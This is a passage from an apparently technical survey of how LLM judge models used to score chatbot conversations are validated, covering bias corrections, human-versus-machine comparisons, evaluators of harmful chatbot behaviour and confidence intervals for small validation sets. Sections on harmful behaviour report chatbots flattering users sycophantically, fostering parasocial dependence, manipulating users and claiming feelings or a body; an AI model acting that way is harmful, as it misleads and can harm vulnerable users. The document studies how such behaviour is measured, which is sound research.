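The method also doesn't remove a bias towards one kind of conversation. If the model in the example gives chatbots two points too many, the correction halves this to one point, but it also halves every other difference between conversations, so the bias is just as large relative to them. The 32 conversations are all between people, so they can't be used to detect such a bias.

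Züfle and colleagues applied the correction to the Voice Arena calls, which brought the judge models' scores much closer together. For overall success, the average distance between two models' scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. However, this test compares the models only with one another, because the human raters compared calls in pairs instead of scoring them. The models could all agree closely and still rate the AI systems too highly.

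### Checks against people in each group

Lu and colleagues compared a scripted negotiation exercise with replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3, and calculated the agreement separately for each kind of text. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the overall quality of the replies. Its Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.52 for all the replies together, 0.63 for the human-written ones and −0.001 for the machine-written ones. Gemini's ratings of the machine-written replies therefore had no relation to people's, which the acceptable-looking combined figure doesn't show. There were only 23 replies of each kind, so both separate figures are rough. A smaller judge model, Llama 3.1, agreed better with people on the machine-written replies when rating how natural they were, with a correlation of 0.30, compared with −0.18 for the human-written ones.

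Showing Gemini six examples with human ratings increased its overall correlation to 0.66 and largely fixed the problem with machine-written replies. But the examples came from the same negotiation that the researchers used for the test. They then used this version of the judge on three other exercises. By its scores, human-written replies again improved more over the conversation than the model's did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers didn't collect human ratings for these exercises, so it's unclear whether the six examples helped there as well.

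Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, asked whether language models can imitate human meetings and debates. They gave a model 30 turns from a real discussion and had it write the next 30 for all the participants. They then used o4-mini as a judge to detect ten kinds of awkward behaviour, such as interrupting or dodging a question, in both the imitation and the real continuation. The comparison is closely matched because both versions start from the same point, but the model wrote every participant's part, whereas a chatbot talks to a person.

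To check o4-mini, five doctoral students marked the same behaviours in 36 of these conversations, or 1,080 turns. They did not know which conversations were real. The table shows how many turns were marked for some of the behaviours, and how well the number per conversation agreed:

| Behaviour | Turns marked by a student, on average | Turns marked by o4-mini | Rank correlation between students | Rank correlation between o4-mini and students |
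|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | 33.4 | 12 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Repeating something needlessly | 18.4 | 23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Failing to answer a question | 16.8 | 38 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Being unclear about what one means | 9.8 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

For unclear remarks, o4-mini correlated highly with the students but marked four times as many turns as they did. It marked only about a third as many interruptions. These errors affect the comparison between people and models. In the full benchmark of 300 discussions, o4-mini found an average of 1.35 unclear turns in the real continuations and none in those that GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time. If it overcounted by the same factor throughout, the true figure for people would be closer to 0.3, and the difference between people and GPT-4.1 would be much smaller. For interruptions, the difference would be larger than it appears. These are rough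 estimates, because Kamoi and colleagues report the agreement for real and imitated conversations together.

The choice of judge model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.1 Instant marked 91 turns as needless repetition and Claude Opus 4 marked 72, compared with the students' average of 18.4. Anyone using either model would conclude that needless repetition is far more common than the students thought.

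An overall score can also hide differences that a count reveals. On a 10-point consistency scale, o4-mini gave the real discussions an average of 5.2 and imitations by a GPT-4.1 trained on human discussions an average of 5.3. But it found 3.8 needless repetitions per imitation and only 0.7 per real discussion. In one imitation, the participants did little except agree with each other.

### When judge models agree only with one another

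Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, developed a scoring guide for emotional support and used it mainly on conversations in which one language model supported another that was playing a person in distress. To test whether the guide would also work on real conversations, they had four judge models from different companies apply it to 74 conversations in which one person supported another. The rank correlations between pairs of judge models ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

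Agreement with the participants was much lower. Across the 64 conversations compared, the rank correlation between the judge models' combined scores and the participants' ratings was about 0.40. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers used a formula that is exact only when there are no ties, and the participants' ratings were bunched near the top of a five-point scale. Kendall's tau, which can allow for ties, was 0.15. Tau is usually lower than the rank correlation for the same data, but a tau of 0.15 would normally correspond to a rank correlation of only about 0.2.

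Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are a poor standard for emotional support, since people agree with one another at only about 0.45. They rely instead on other evidence, such as agreement between different judge models, and take the results on the 74 conversations as a sign that the guide measures something real. Human ratings of emotional support are noisy, but judge models can agree because they have learned the same tendencies from similar training data, as when Sonnet 5 repeated most of Opus 5's disagreements with the experts in the voice benchmark. High agreement between models shows only that another model would probably give similar scores, not that the scores reflect how well someone was supported.

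### Telling people from machines

An evaluator might treat chatbots differently because it recognises them. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested how well GPT-4o could recognise them. Students questioned an unseen partner by text for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a person or an AI. The partner was an AI, usually GPT-4o instructed to pass as human, in 395 of the 616 conversations. Fifty other students read some of the transcripts and judged whether the partner was a person or an AI, and so did GPT-4o.

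| Who decided | Correct overall | Correct about people | Correct about AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| Students who read transcripts | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 25% |

GPT-4o labelled 81% of the transcripts human, so it was usually right about people and usually wrong about AIs. It correctly labelled ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, an AI 84% of the time. But when the chat partner was GPT-4o with instructions to write casually and make spelling mistakes, the GPT-4o judge labelled it human 95% of the time, and the students who read the transcripts did so 84% of the time.

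The overall percentages exaggerate how much worse GPT-4o was. Nearly two thirds of the partners were AIs, so someone who always answered "AI" would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the students who asked the questions. With equal numbers of people and AIs, GPT-4o would have been right about 58% of the time and the students who read transcripts 63%.

The formula leads to the same conclusion for the control. GPT-4o detected AIs with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.92, so the factor (sensitivity + specificity − 1) was 0.17. If a researcher used GPT-4o to compare the share of AIs in two online forums, the measured difference would be about a sixth of the true difference. The factor for the student readers was also low, at 0.26.

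GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may be much better at recognising AI writing. A judge model that can't recognise AI writing can still be biased towards it if it gives higher scores to a fluent, orderly style.

### Do judge models prefer machine-written text?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI–AI bias*, borrowed a method from studies of hiring discrimination. They had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between two options, one presented by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the one presented by a language model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a 2026 reanalysis, the models seemed to share a general preference for machine-written text, with no sign that each favoured its own writing most.

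A preference for machine-written text is a bias only if people don't share it, so the most useful studies include human ratings of the same texts. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback written for students by teaching assistants and by a language model. The judge model scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did and the language model's feedback higher. If the same thing happened with conversations, the evaluator's errors would differ between human and chatbot conversations, and a human control can't correct for that.

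The pattern was similar for short stories in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). The judge model's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 qualities. Unlike the human raters, it favoured stories by language models, even though nothing in the texts named their source. On six of the qualities, including originality, it gave every machine-written story a perfect score, so those scores were no help in choosing between them either.

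Sometimes the machine-written text is better. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of replies to therapy clients. Each pair had one reply from a human therapist and one from GPT-5.2. The experts gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for overall quality and the therapist 3.52. A judge model that scored both equally would have been wrong about these replies. However, the therapist's replies were short extracts from sessions, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

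*Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes the same objection to earlier studies of self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favour its own answers. A good model's answers deserve high scores, so a high score alone is not evidence of bias. It proposes subtracting a "gold" score, which stands for the answer's actual quality, from the judge's score and treating only the remainder as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add that a judge model is often uncertain about questions it got wrong, so it may pick its own bad answer more or less at random. They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and checked whether the judge still picked the bad answer. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average 39% probability of being better, only about 7 percentage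 points more than it gave other models' equally poor answers. About half of the results in the studies they repeated were no longer statistically significant after this correction.

These corrections weaken the evidence that judge models favour themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether the models favour machines over people. Most of the comparisons are between two models' answers, and the gold scores for open-ended questions came from a panel of three other language models. If all models favour machine-written text, the panel will too, and subtracting its scores will hide the judge's bias. Human ratings are needed to detect a bias that all the models share.

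Formatting may explain part of it. *Judging the Judges* (2026), an unrelated paper with the same main title as Rathi and colleagues' study, tested five judge models on 30 pairs of texts with and without markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. Four chose the formatted version more often than human readers did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did. Chatbots use this formatting much more than people do in ordinary conversation, so it is sensible to remove it from both groups before scoring them, unless the evaluator is meant to assess formatting.

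Author labels can also change the scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judge models scored the same text differently depending on the author named in the label. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival company's model, so the effect is not always in a model's own favour. It occurred with both human-written and machine-written texts. Hiding the source prevents this, though it can't prevent a preference for a certain style.

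Judge models don't always prefer the machine. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly preferred the scripted human replies in Lu and colleagues' exercises. The preference can also depend on which judge model researchers use. In *MirrorBench*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o imitate the user's side of real chatbot conversations and asked judge models which user sounded more human. GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly preferred the imitation to the real person, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no preference or preferred the real person.

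*MirrorBench* includes a "human–human" condition that compares a real user's transcript with itself, so it is not a control that uses a conversation between two people. The judge should choose each copy half the time, and any other result points to a fault in the procedure. This comparison can't reveal a preference for machine-written text, because neither copy is machine-written.

### How pooling inflates a correlation

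When researchers validate an evaluator on human and chatbot conversations together, it can get a high correlation just by telling the groups apart, as in the USR study. The FED ratings of whole conversations, which averaged 3.10 for Mitsuku, 4.11 for Meena and 4.60 for people, show how high it can get. Imagine an evaluator that recognises which of the three took part and always gives that group's average as its score. It knows nothing else about the conversation. Its Pearson correlation with the human ratings depends on how much the ratings vary between groups and within them:

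r = s_between / √(s_between² + s_within²)

The three averages, weighted by number of conversations, have a standard deviation of 0.63. Assuming the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.63 / √(0.63² + 0.6²), or about 0.73. That is higher than most correlations that judge models achieve on whole conversations, yet this evaluator could not distinguish a good Meena conversation from a bad one.

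The size of the effect depends on how far apart the groups' averages are. With only Meena and people, whose averages differ by 0.49 points, the same evaluator would have a correlation of about 0.38. With only Mitsuku and people, the correlation would be about 0.78. Adding a poor chatbot to the validation set can therefore make almost any evaluator look better.

An evaluator can also have a high pooled correlation with human ratings and still rank the chatbot and people in the wrong order. Suppose another evaluator matches the human ratings of people's conversations exactly, but scores every Meena conversation 0.8 points too high. It would give Meena an average of 4.91 and people 4.60, wrongly putting the chatbot ahead. Its correlation with the human ratings across both groups would still be about 0.80.

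By calculating the correlation within each group, researchers can detect the first evaluator's problem, which is that it can't rank any two conversations with the same partner. The second evaluator's correlation is a perfect 1 in both groups, so to detect its error they also need the average signed difference between its scores and the human scores in each group, which would be 0 for people and +0.8 for Meena. If an evaluator gives labels rather than scores, they need its sensitivity and specificity in each group instead.

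*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, a 2025 benchmark, suits these checks. Nine language models and a person each responded to the same 1,000 conversations, and judge models and three experts with psychiatric training rated the responses on the same five-point scales. The experts didn't know who or what had written each response. With ratings like these, researchers can see whether a judge model scores the human's responses lower than the experts do. If it does, they can use the experts' ratings to correct the comparison.

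## How evaluators of harmful chatbot behaviour have been validated

Researchers also use judge models to look for chatbot behaviour that could harm people, such as encouraging emotional dependence or going along with a plan to steal. These judges can leave someone in danger by missing a case, or interrupt a harmless conversation with a false alarm. The published checks of these judges vary widely. In one, 37 people labelled 924 exchanges, while another used no human labels.

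### Human-like behaviour

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, an evaluator that covers 14 behaviours that may lead people to treat a chatbot as a person. Some are claims the chatbot makes about itself, such as having a childhood, a body or emotions. Others build a relationship with the user, such as empathy or validation (affirming that the user's feelings and opinions are legitimate). Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. A program counted first-person pronouns, and three judge models voted on whether each chatbot message showed the other 13 behaviours.

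To check the judges, 37 paid raters labelled 924 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply. Three people rated each exchange, and the instructions told them that both speakers were human. The researchers compared each judge model with one of the three raters, and the other two raters with each other, which is a fair comparison. The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, or better. The main exception was GPT-4 Turbo on validation. But for some behaviours, the raters hardly agreed at all:

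| Behaviour | Raw agreement between raters | Krippendorff's alpha | Weighted precision of the judges' majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Sentience | 69% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Validation | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Calling the relationship a friendship or romance | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The last two rows have similar alphas for different reasons. Raters found empathy in about half of the exchanges, so two people answering at random would have agreed 50% of the time. The actual raters agreed only 56% of the time. For friendship or romance, the agreement and alpha together imply that raters said yes only about 2.5% of the time, so nearly all their agreement was about its absence. Weighted precision can also be high because one label is rare. It averages how often the judges' "yes" and "no" labels were right, giving more weight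 to the more common label. The judges scored 1.00 for friendship or romance, but a program that never flagged either would score about 0.95.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether these behaviours affect real users. They randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was told that it was sentient and had a body, and that it should agree to go on a run if the user suggested one. The other was told not to express empathy or use the word "I". People then rated how natural, lifelike, human-like and conscious the chatbot seemed. The first version averaged 4.00 out of 5 and the second averaged 3.25. The test statistics imply that if one user of each version were picked at random, the user of the first would give the higher rating about 71% of the time.

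Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated from the wording how strongly they treated it as a person. The difference between versions was statistically significant but tiny. By the same calculation, a user of the first version would score higher 52% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

The experiment supports the idea that these behaviours make a chatbot seem more human. It provides weaker support for AnthroBench's scores of ordinary chatbots, because the experiment compared two opposite versions, while the four chatbots in the benchmark behaved similarly. A stricter test would score each participant's conversation and check whether the chatbot seemed more human to participants whose conversations scored higher.

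The pilot study *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* was less encouraging. It built three chatbots and compared users' impressions of how human they seemed with an automated score, and the two did not align well. *HumT DumT* (2025) describes one score of this kind, in which a language model calculates how much more likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". Such a score reflects only the tone of the wording, while users may also react to what the chatbot claims about itself or how well it follows the conversation. Three chatbots are too few to show that automated scores fail in general.

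### Attachment and companionship

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, tested an evaluator for parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds, in this case between a user and a chatbot). They used Claude to generate 30 conversations of 20 messages each: ten in which a parasocial relationship develops, ten in which the chatbot is merely sycophantic (it flatters the user or agrees too readily), and ten that show neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then processed each conversation one message at a time and, after every message, classified the relationship five times as parasocial or not. The researchers compared these classifications with the categories of the generated conversations, not with human ratings.

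The results depended on how many of the five votes the evaluator needed to flag a conversation:

| Votes needed | Parasocial conversations flagged | Sycophantic conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 80% |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% |

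False alarms add up because the evaluator has 20 chances to raise one in each conversation. Under the majority rule, it flagged only 14 of the 200 messages (7%) in the sycophantic conversations, but these were enough to flag six of the ten conversations. Real conversations can be much longer. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per message would affect 18% of conversations with 20 messages and 63% of those with 100.

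The parasocial conversations were probably easy to recognise. Rath and colleagues note that signs of attachment often emerge gradually, but under the strictest rule their evaluator needed only 2.2 messages on average to identify one. In one conversation, the user's opening message was enough. It said that the media lies and that the chatbot was now the only source the user trusted.

Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, studied conversations in which two language models played friends or a couple. They prompted some of the models to adopt what psychologists call an attachment style, which is how someone behaves in close relationships. For example, preoccupied people worry about rejection, dismissing people avoid closeness, and fearful people do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 then scored qualities such as emotional support. These scores measure how good a companion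 a model is and leave out emotional dependence, so they relate to harm only indirectly.

Four student volunteers scored 192 of the dialogues, 32 from each of six models. The researchers report a rank agreement of 0.545 between the people and each judge model. This compares two rankings of the six models, not the scores of the 192 dialogues:

| Model | Average rank from the four people | Claude's rank | GPT-5's rank |
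|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.0 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to be fearful | 3.0 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted to be preoccupied | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted to be secure | 4.25 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted to be dismissing | 5.75 | 6 | 6 |

The figure of 0.545 is the Pearson correlation between the people's average ranks and either judge's ranks. The Spearman correlation is only about 0.35, and even that depends on the dismissing version of DeepSeek, which the researchers had instructed to be a distant companion. Among the other five models, the correlation is about −0.15.

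The people did not agree very well with each other either. The rank correlation between two of them averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.94 between the two judge models. The largest disagreement between people and judges was over the preoccupied version of DeepSeek, a companion prompted to fear rejection. Both judges ranked it first, while three of the four people ranked it fourth or fifth. This is worrying because a developer who relied on the judges would have chosen it.

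### Ethical guidance and unsafe conversations

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who talk about misconduct and become more defiant as the conversation goes on. GPT-4o scored the replies of five chatbots from 1 to 10 on four qualities. Three graduate-level researchers who had not co-written the paper then rated 70 of the dialogues blind, using the same instructions as GPT-4o.

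The reliability of the three raters' average was between 0.68 and 0.72. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives a rough estimate of how well one more human rater would have matched that average:

| Quality | Rank correlation of GPT-4o with the raters' average | Estimate for one more human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Being specific and engaging | 0.38 | 0.57 |
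| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

GPT-4o did about as well as a person on empathy and tone, but worse on the other two qualities, including ethical guidance. Ethical guidance is the quality most closely related to harm, because it covers whether the chatbot notices wrongdoing and responds properly. Deng and colleagues' raters were about as reliable on ethical guidance (0.69) as on tone (0.68), although the paper suggests that people agree less on ethical questions. The sample also included one much weaker chatbot, which GPT-4o gave an average of 4.3, compared with 7.0 to 7.8 for the others. Including a much weaker chatbot usually raises the correlation.

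*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) instead used real conversations, drawn from 43,851 excerpts of chats with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Six language models screened the excerpts, and the researchers kept a selection of those that at least four models had labelled unsafe. After cleaning, 2,123 conversations remained. One annotator assigned each to one of eight harmful categories, such as manipulation or verbal aggression, or marked it as harmless.

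Twenty judge models sorted the same conversations, and their most common answer agreed with the annotator's at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while consulting the models' answers. The judges' accuracy against these revised labels ranged from 26% for Llama-3-8B to about 86% for GPT-4o.

The screening limits what the benchmark can measure. If most of the screening models missed some kind of harm, conversations containing it never entered the collection, so nobody can tell how often the judges would miss it. The 465 harmless conversations are also unusual, because they had already misled most of the screening models. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9% and Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90%. All three would probably do better on ordinary harmless conversations.

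However, these false alarm rates don't quite fit the description of the screening. If at least four of the six screening models had flagged every harmless conversation, their false alarm rates would add up to at least 4, but they add up to 2.68. Each model gave both a verdict of safe or unsafe and a category, so the researchers may have used different answers for the screening and for the false alarm rates.

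Of the 20 judges, 16 had a precision below 80% for the harmless category, meaning that more than a fifth of the conversations they called harmless were harmful according to the final labels. Ren and colleagues cite this as part of their evidence that the judges tend to raise false alarms, but low precision here means that the judges missed harm. Mistral Medium 3 raised many false alarms yet had a precision of 100%, because it called very few conversations harmless and was right about all of them.

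### Weaknesses that recur

Showing annotators a judge model's labels can increase agreement without making the model better. Suppose an annotator and the judge disagree on 30 of 100 conversations. If the annotator reviews those 30 and adopts the judge's label for 15, agreement rises from 70% to 85%. Some of the changes may correct real mistakes, but reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both made. It would be safer to have a second person label the conversations without seeing the judge's labels, and to also report accuracy against the original labels.

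Authors who rate conversations themselves know what the evaluator is supposed to find, and they have often written its instructions. The three experts in Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy were also co-authors, and AICompanionBench's first author decided which conversations to remove as noise. Deng and colleagues improved on this by using outside raters, but those raters worked from the same scoring instructions as the GPT-4o judge. Their agreement with GPT-4o therefore shows how well it followed the instructions, not whether the instructions describe harm correctly.

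Most of these validations also rely on conversations in which a language model played the user. A model told what to write probably produces clearer examples than real conversations do. In Rath and colleagues' set, the sycophantic conversations were the closest to borderline, and they caused most of the errors. A harder set might include a lonely user who finds the chatbot easier to talk to than colleagues but still sees friends every week.

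Harmful conversations are also much more common in these test sets than in everyday use. A third of Rath and colleagues' conversations are parasocial, 78% of those in AICompanionBench are harmful by the final labels, and Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included extra examples of rare behaviours. Oversampling harm is a sensible way to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. But when harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, so the accuracy and precision measured on these sets don't carry over to everyday use.

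Researchers can also fit an evaluator to its test without meaning to. Rath and colleagues compared three voting rules on the same 30 conversations and found that unanimity made no errors. They had a good reason to prefer it, because a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, whereas the evaluator can still catch a missed case at the next message. But the rule would have to be tested on new conversations to find out whether it still makes no errors. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their judges only examples of messages that don't show a behaviour, because adding positive examples had caused more false alarms in pilot experiments. Adjustments like this are fine as long as the final agreement is measured on conversations that weren't used to make them.

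### What a human–human control would add

None of these five evaluations compares chatbots with people in the same role, although friends also flatter, persuade and express attachment. In AnthroBench, all four chatbots validated the user in more than half of their messages, but a good friend might do the same for someone with burnout. AnthroBench's eight scenarios, which include burnout and planning a trip, would be easy to give to pairs of friends.

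The need for a control is even clearer for romantic companions. Nearly half of the conversations in AICompanionBench fall under sexual behaviour, a category that covers both unwanted advances and sexual conversations that the user enjoys. A judge applying this definition to messages between couples would probably flag many of them, so the figure doesn't show that Replika behaved worse than a human partner would have.

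Human conversations could also expose false alarms. A parasocial relationship is one-sided by definition, so Rath and colleagues' evaluator would be wrong to flag messages between two close friends. But the same affectionate words can appear in a mutual friendship and in a user's one-sided relationship with a chatbot, so raters who don't know who is speaking can't apply the definition. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to score something visible in the text, such as discouraging the other person from seeing friends.

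### Whether human conduct is the right standard

One objection to a human control is that some conduct is a concern however rarely it occurs. The fact that people sometimes encourage others to commit suicide does not excuse a chatbot that does so. Rare faults also add up when a chatbot has many users. In a collection of 1.5 million conversations, like the one Sharma and colleagues studied, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would affect 150 of them, no matter how common it is among people.

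The human rate can also be the wrong standard because the same sentence means something different when a chatbot says it. In one AnthroBench conversation, a user asks for help with anxiety at parties, and the chatbot describes what has worked for it, such as arriving early and stepping outside for a few minutes. A friend who said this would be sharing useful experience, but the chatbot has none. *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (Diefenbach and Ullrich, 2026) argues that the apparent similarity to human conversation is part of the ethical problem because it activates misleading ideas about AI. On this view, a chatbot that told personal stories as often as people do would be worse than one that never did.

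This argument is convincing for false claims and encouragement of self-harm, but less so for flattery or warmth, which are normal in friendly conversation and become harmful mainly in excess. A rule against every instance would produce something like the second chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, which was meant to show no empathy. For such behaviour, human conversations help show how much is normal, even if developers decide to aim lower.

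Whether a study needs a human control therefore depends on its claim. It needs one to claim that chatbots flatter more than people do, but not to claim that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 40 conversations. Without a second group, though, the evaluator's errors can't cancel out. For conduct this serious, people should read all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest.

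## What a small validation set can prove

A validation set is a sample, so a different few dozen conversations would have produced a different agreement figure. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much the figure could vary between samples. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Here, the true value is the agreement researchers would find if people rated the whole pool of conversations. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for careless raters or test conversations that are easier than real ones.

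### Accuracy

If an evaluator gives the same label as people on 27 of 30 conversations, its agreement rate is 90%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share p̂ of n conversations is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Here it runs from 79% to 101%, although agreement can't exceed 100%. If the evaluator matches people on all 30, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, although the evaluator could still disagree with people on other conversations.

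These intervals are usually too narrow in less extreme cases as well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of small tests with known answers. With 100 questions per test, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) looked at accurate classifiers tested on fewer than 50 texts, and found some cases where the interval contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

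The Wilson interval works much better. If the evaluator matches people on k of n conversations, the interval is

[k + z²/2 ± z · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The effect is close to adding two matches and two mismatches to the data, which pulls the estimate towards 50% and stops the interval from vanishing. For 27 of 30, it gives (28.92 ± 3.75) / 33.84, or about 74% to 97%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a simple Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no data.

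An evaluator with a true accuracy of 88.4% would get 30 conversations in a row right 2.5% of the time, so the exact 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 30 conversations starts at about 88%. Rath and colleagues' evaluator of parasocial relationships got a perfect score on 30 conversations under its strictest voting rule. But only ten of them were parasocial, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%, and with only 20 other conversations, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

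A small set can more easily prove that an evaluator is bad than that it is good. If the evaluator matches people on only 15 of 30 conversations, the Wilson interval for agreement runs from 33% to 67%, so we can reject the evaluator for any use that needs 80%.

Larger sets leave some doubt too. In the voice benchmark, Claude Opus 5 matched the experts' majority on 89.3% of 140 speakers' parts, with an interval of 83% to 93%. Pairs of experts matched each other on 77–88%, so 140 parts are too few to show that Opus 5 did better than the most consistent pair.

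Sensitivity requires the most labelling, because only conversations that contain the fault count towards it. Anglin calculates that researchers need about 40 such conversations to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 percentage points, and 145 to estimate it to within 5. If 2% of conversations contain the fault, people would have to read about 7,250 randomly chosen ones to find 145.

### Correlation

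The usual interval for a correlation relies on Fisher's transformation. Correlations can't go above 1, so the sampling error of a high correlation is lopsided. The transformation stretches the scale near the ends to make the error roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 95% margin on the new scale is 1.96 / √(n − 3). The last step is to convert both ends of the resulting interval back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.50 on 30 dialogues, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.377. The interval from 0.172 to 0.926 converts back to correlations of 0.17 to 0.73, so the evaluator could be nearly useless or quite good.

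This table shows how slowly the intervals shrink:

| Conversations | Interval for an accuracy of 90% | Interval for a correlation of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Gandhi and colleagues used 50 examples to decide which qualities Claude Opus 4.5 could judge. They kept qualities with correlations above 0.5 and dropped others, such as style, which had a correlation of 0.35. With 50 examples, the 95% confidence interval for style runs from 0.08 to 0.57, so chance may explain part of the gap between the qualities they dropped and the ones they kept.

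The best evaluator of overall quality in DSTC12 had a rank correlation of 0.377 with the students' ratings, on at most 120 conversations. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.52. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists a correction for rank correlations that multiplies the margin by √(1 + r²/2), but here the correction only moves the upper end to 0.53. The competing teams' results, 0.310 and 0.312, are well inside the interval.

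Fisher's method assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, which ratings from 1 to 5 often don't. The main alternative is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw a new sample of the same size from their data, with some conversations repeated and others left out, and recalculate the correlation. They do this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the correlations is significant. In Lu and colleagues' negotiation exercise, Gemini 2.0 Flash's correlation with people was 0.63 on 23 human-written replies and about 0 on 23 machine-written ones. The intervals, 0.29 to 0.83 and −0.41 to 0.41, overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The test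 treats the replies as independent, though they all came from one negotiation.

### Comparing two evaluators on the same conversations

Many papers report only that each evaluator's correlation is significantly different from zero. Ji and colleagues call this "an extremely low bar", since even a very weak correlation passes it if the sample is large. With 500 conversations, a correlation of 0.09 is enough. This test also doesn't help to rank evaluators. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives the example of two metrics with correlations of 0.70 and 0.72 on the same 500 human judgements. Both are far from zero, but this doesn't show whether the second metric is really better.

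The direct test for Gemini doesn't apply here, because it assumes two separate sets of replies. When two evaluators score the same conversations, they share much of their luck. If the raters happened to be careless with a few conversations, both correlations fall together and the difference between them may hardly change. A paired test takes this into account. The most common one is Williams's test, which also uses the correlation between the two evaluators. If A and B are the evaluators and H is the human rating,

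t = (r_AH − r_BH) · √[(n − 1)(1 + r_AB) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r_AH + r_BH)²(1 − r_AB)³)]

where K = 1 − r_AH² − r_BH² − r_AB² + 2 · r_AH · r_BH · r_AB. Researchers compare the result with a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For 120 conversations, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above 1.98 or below −1.98.

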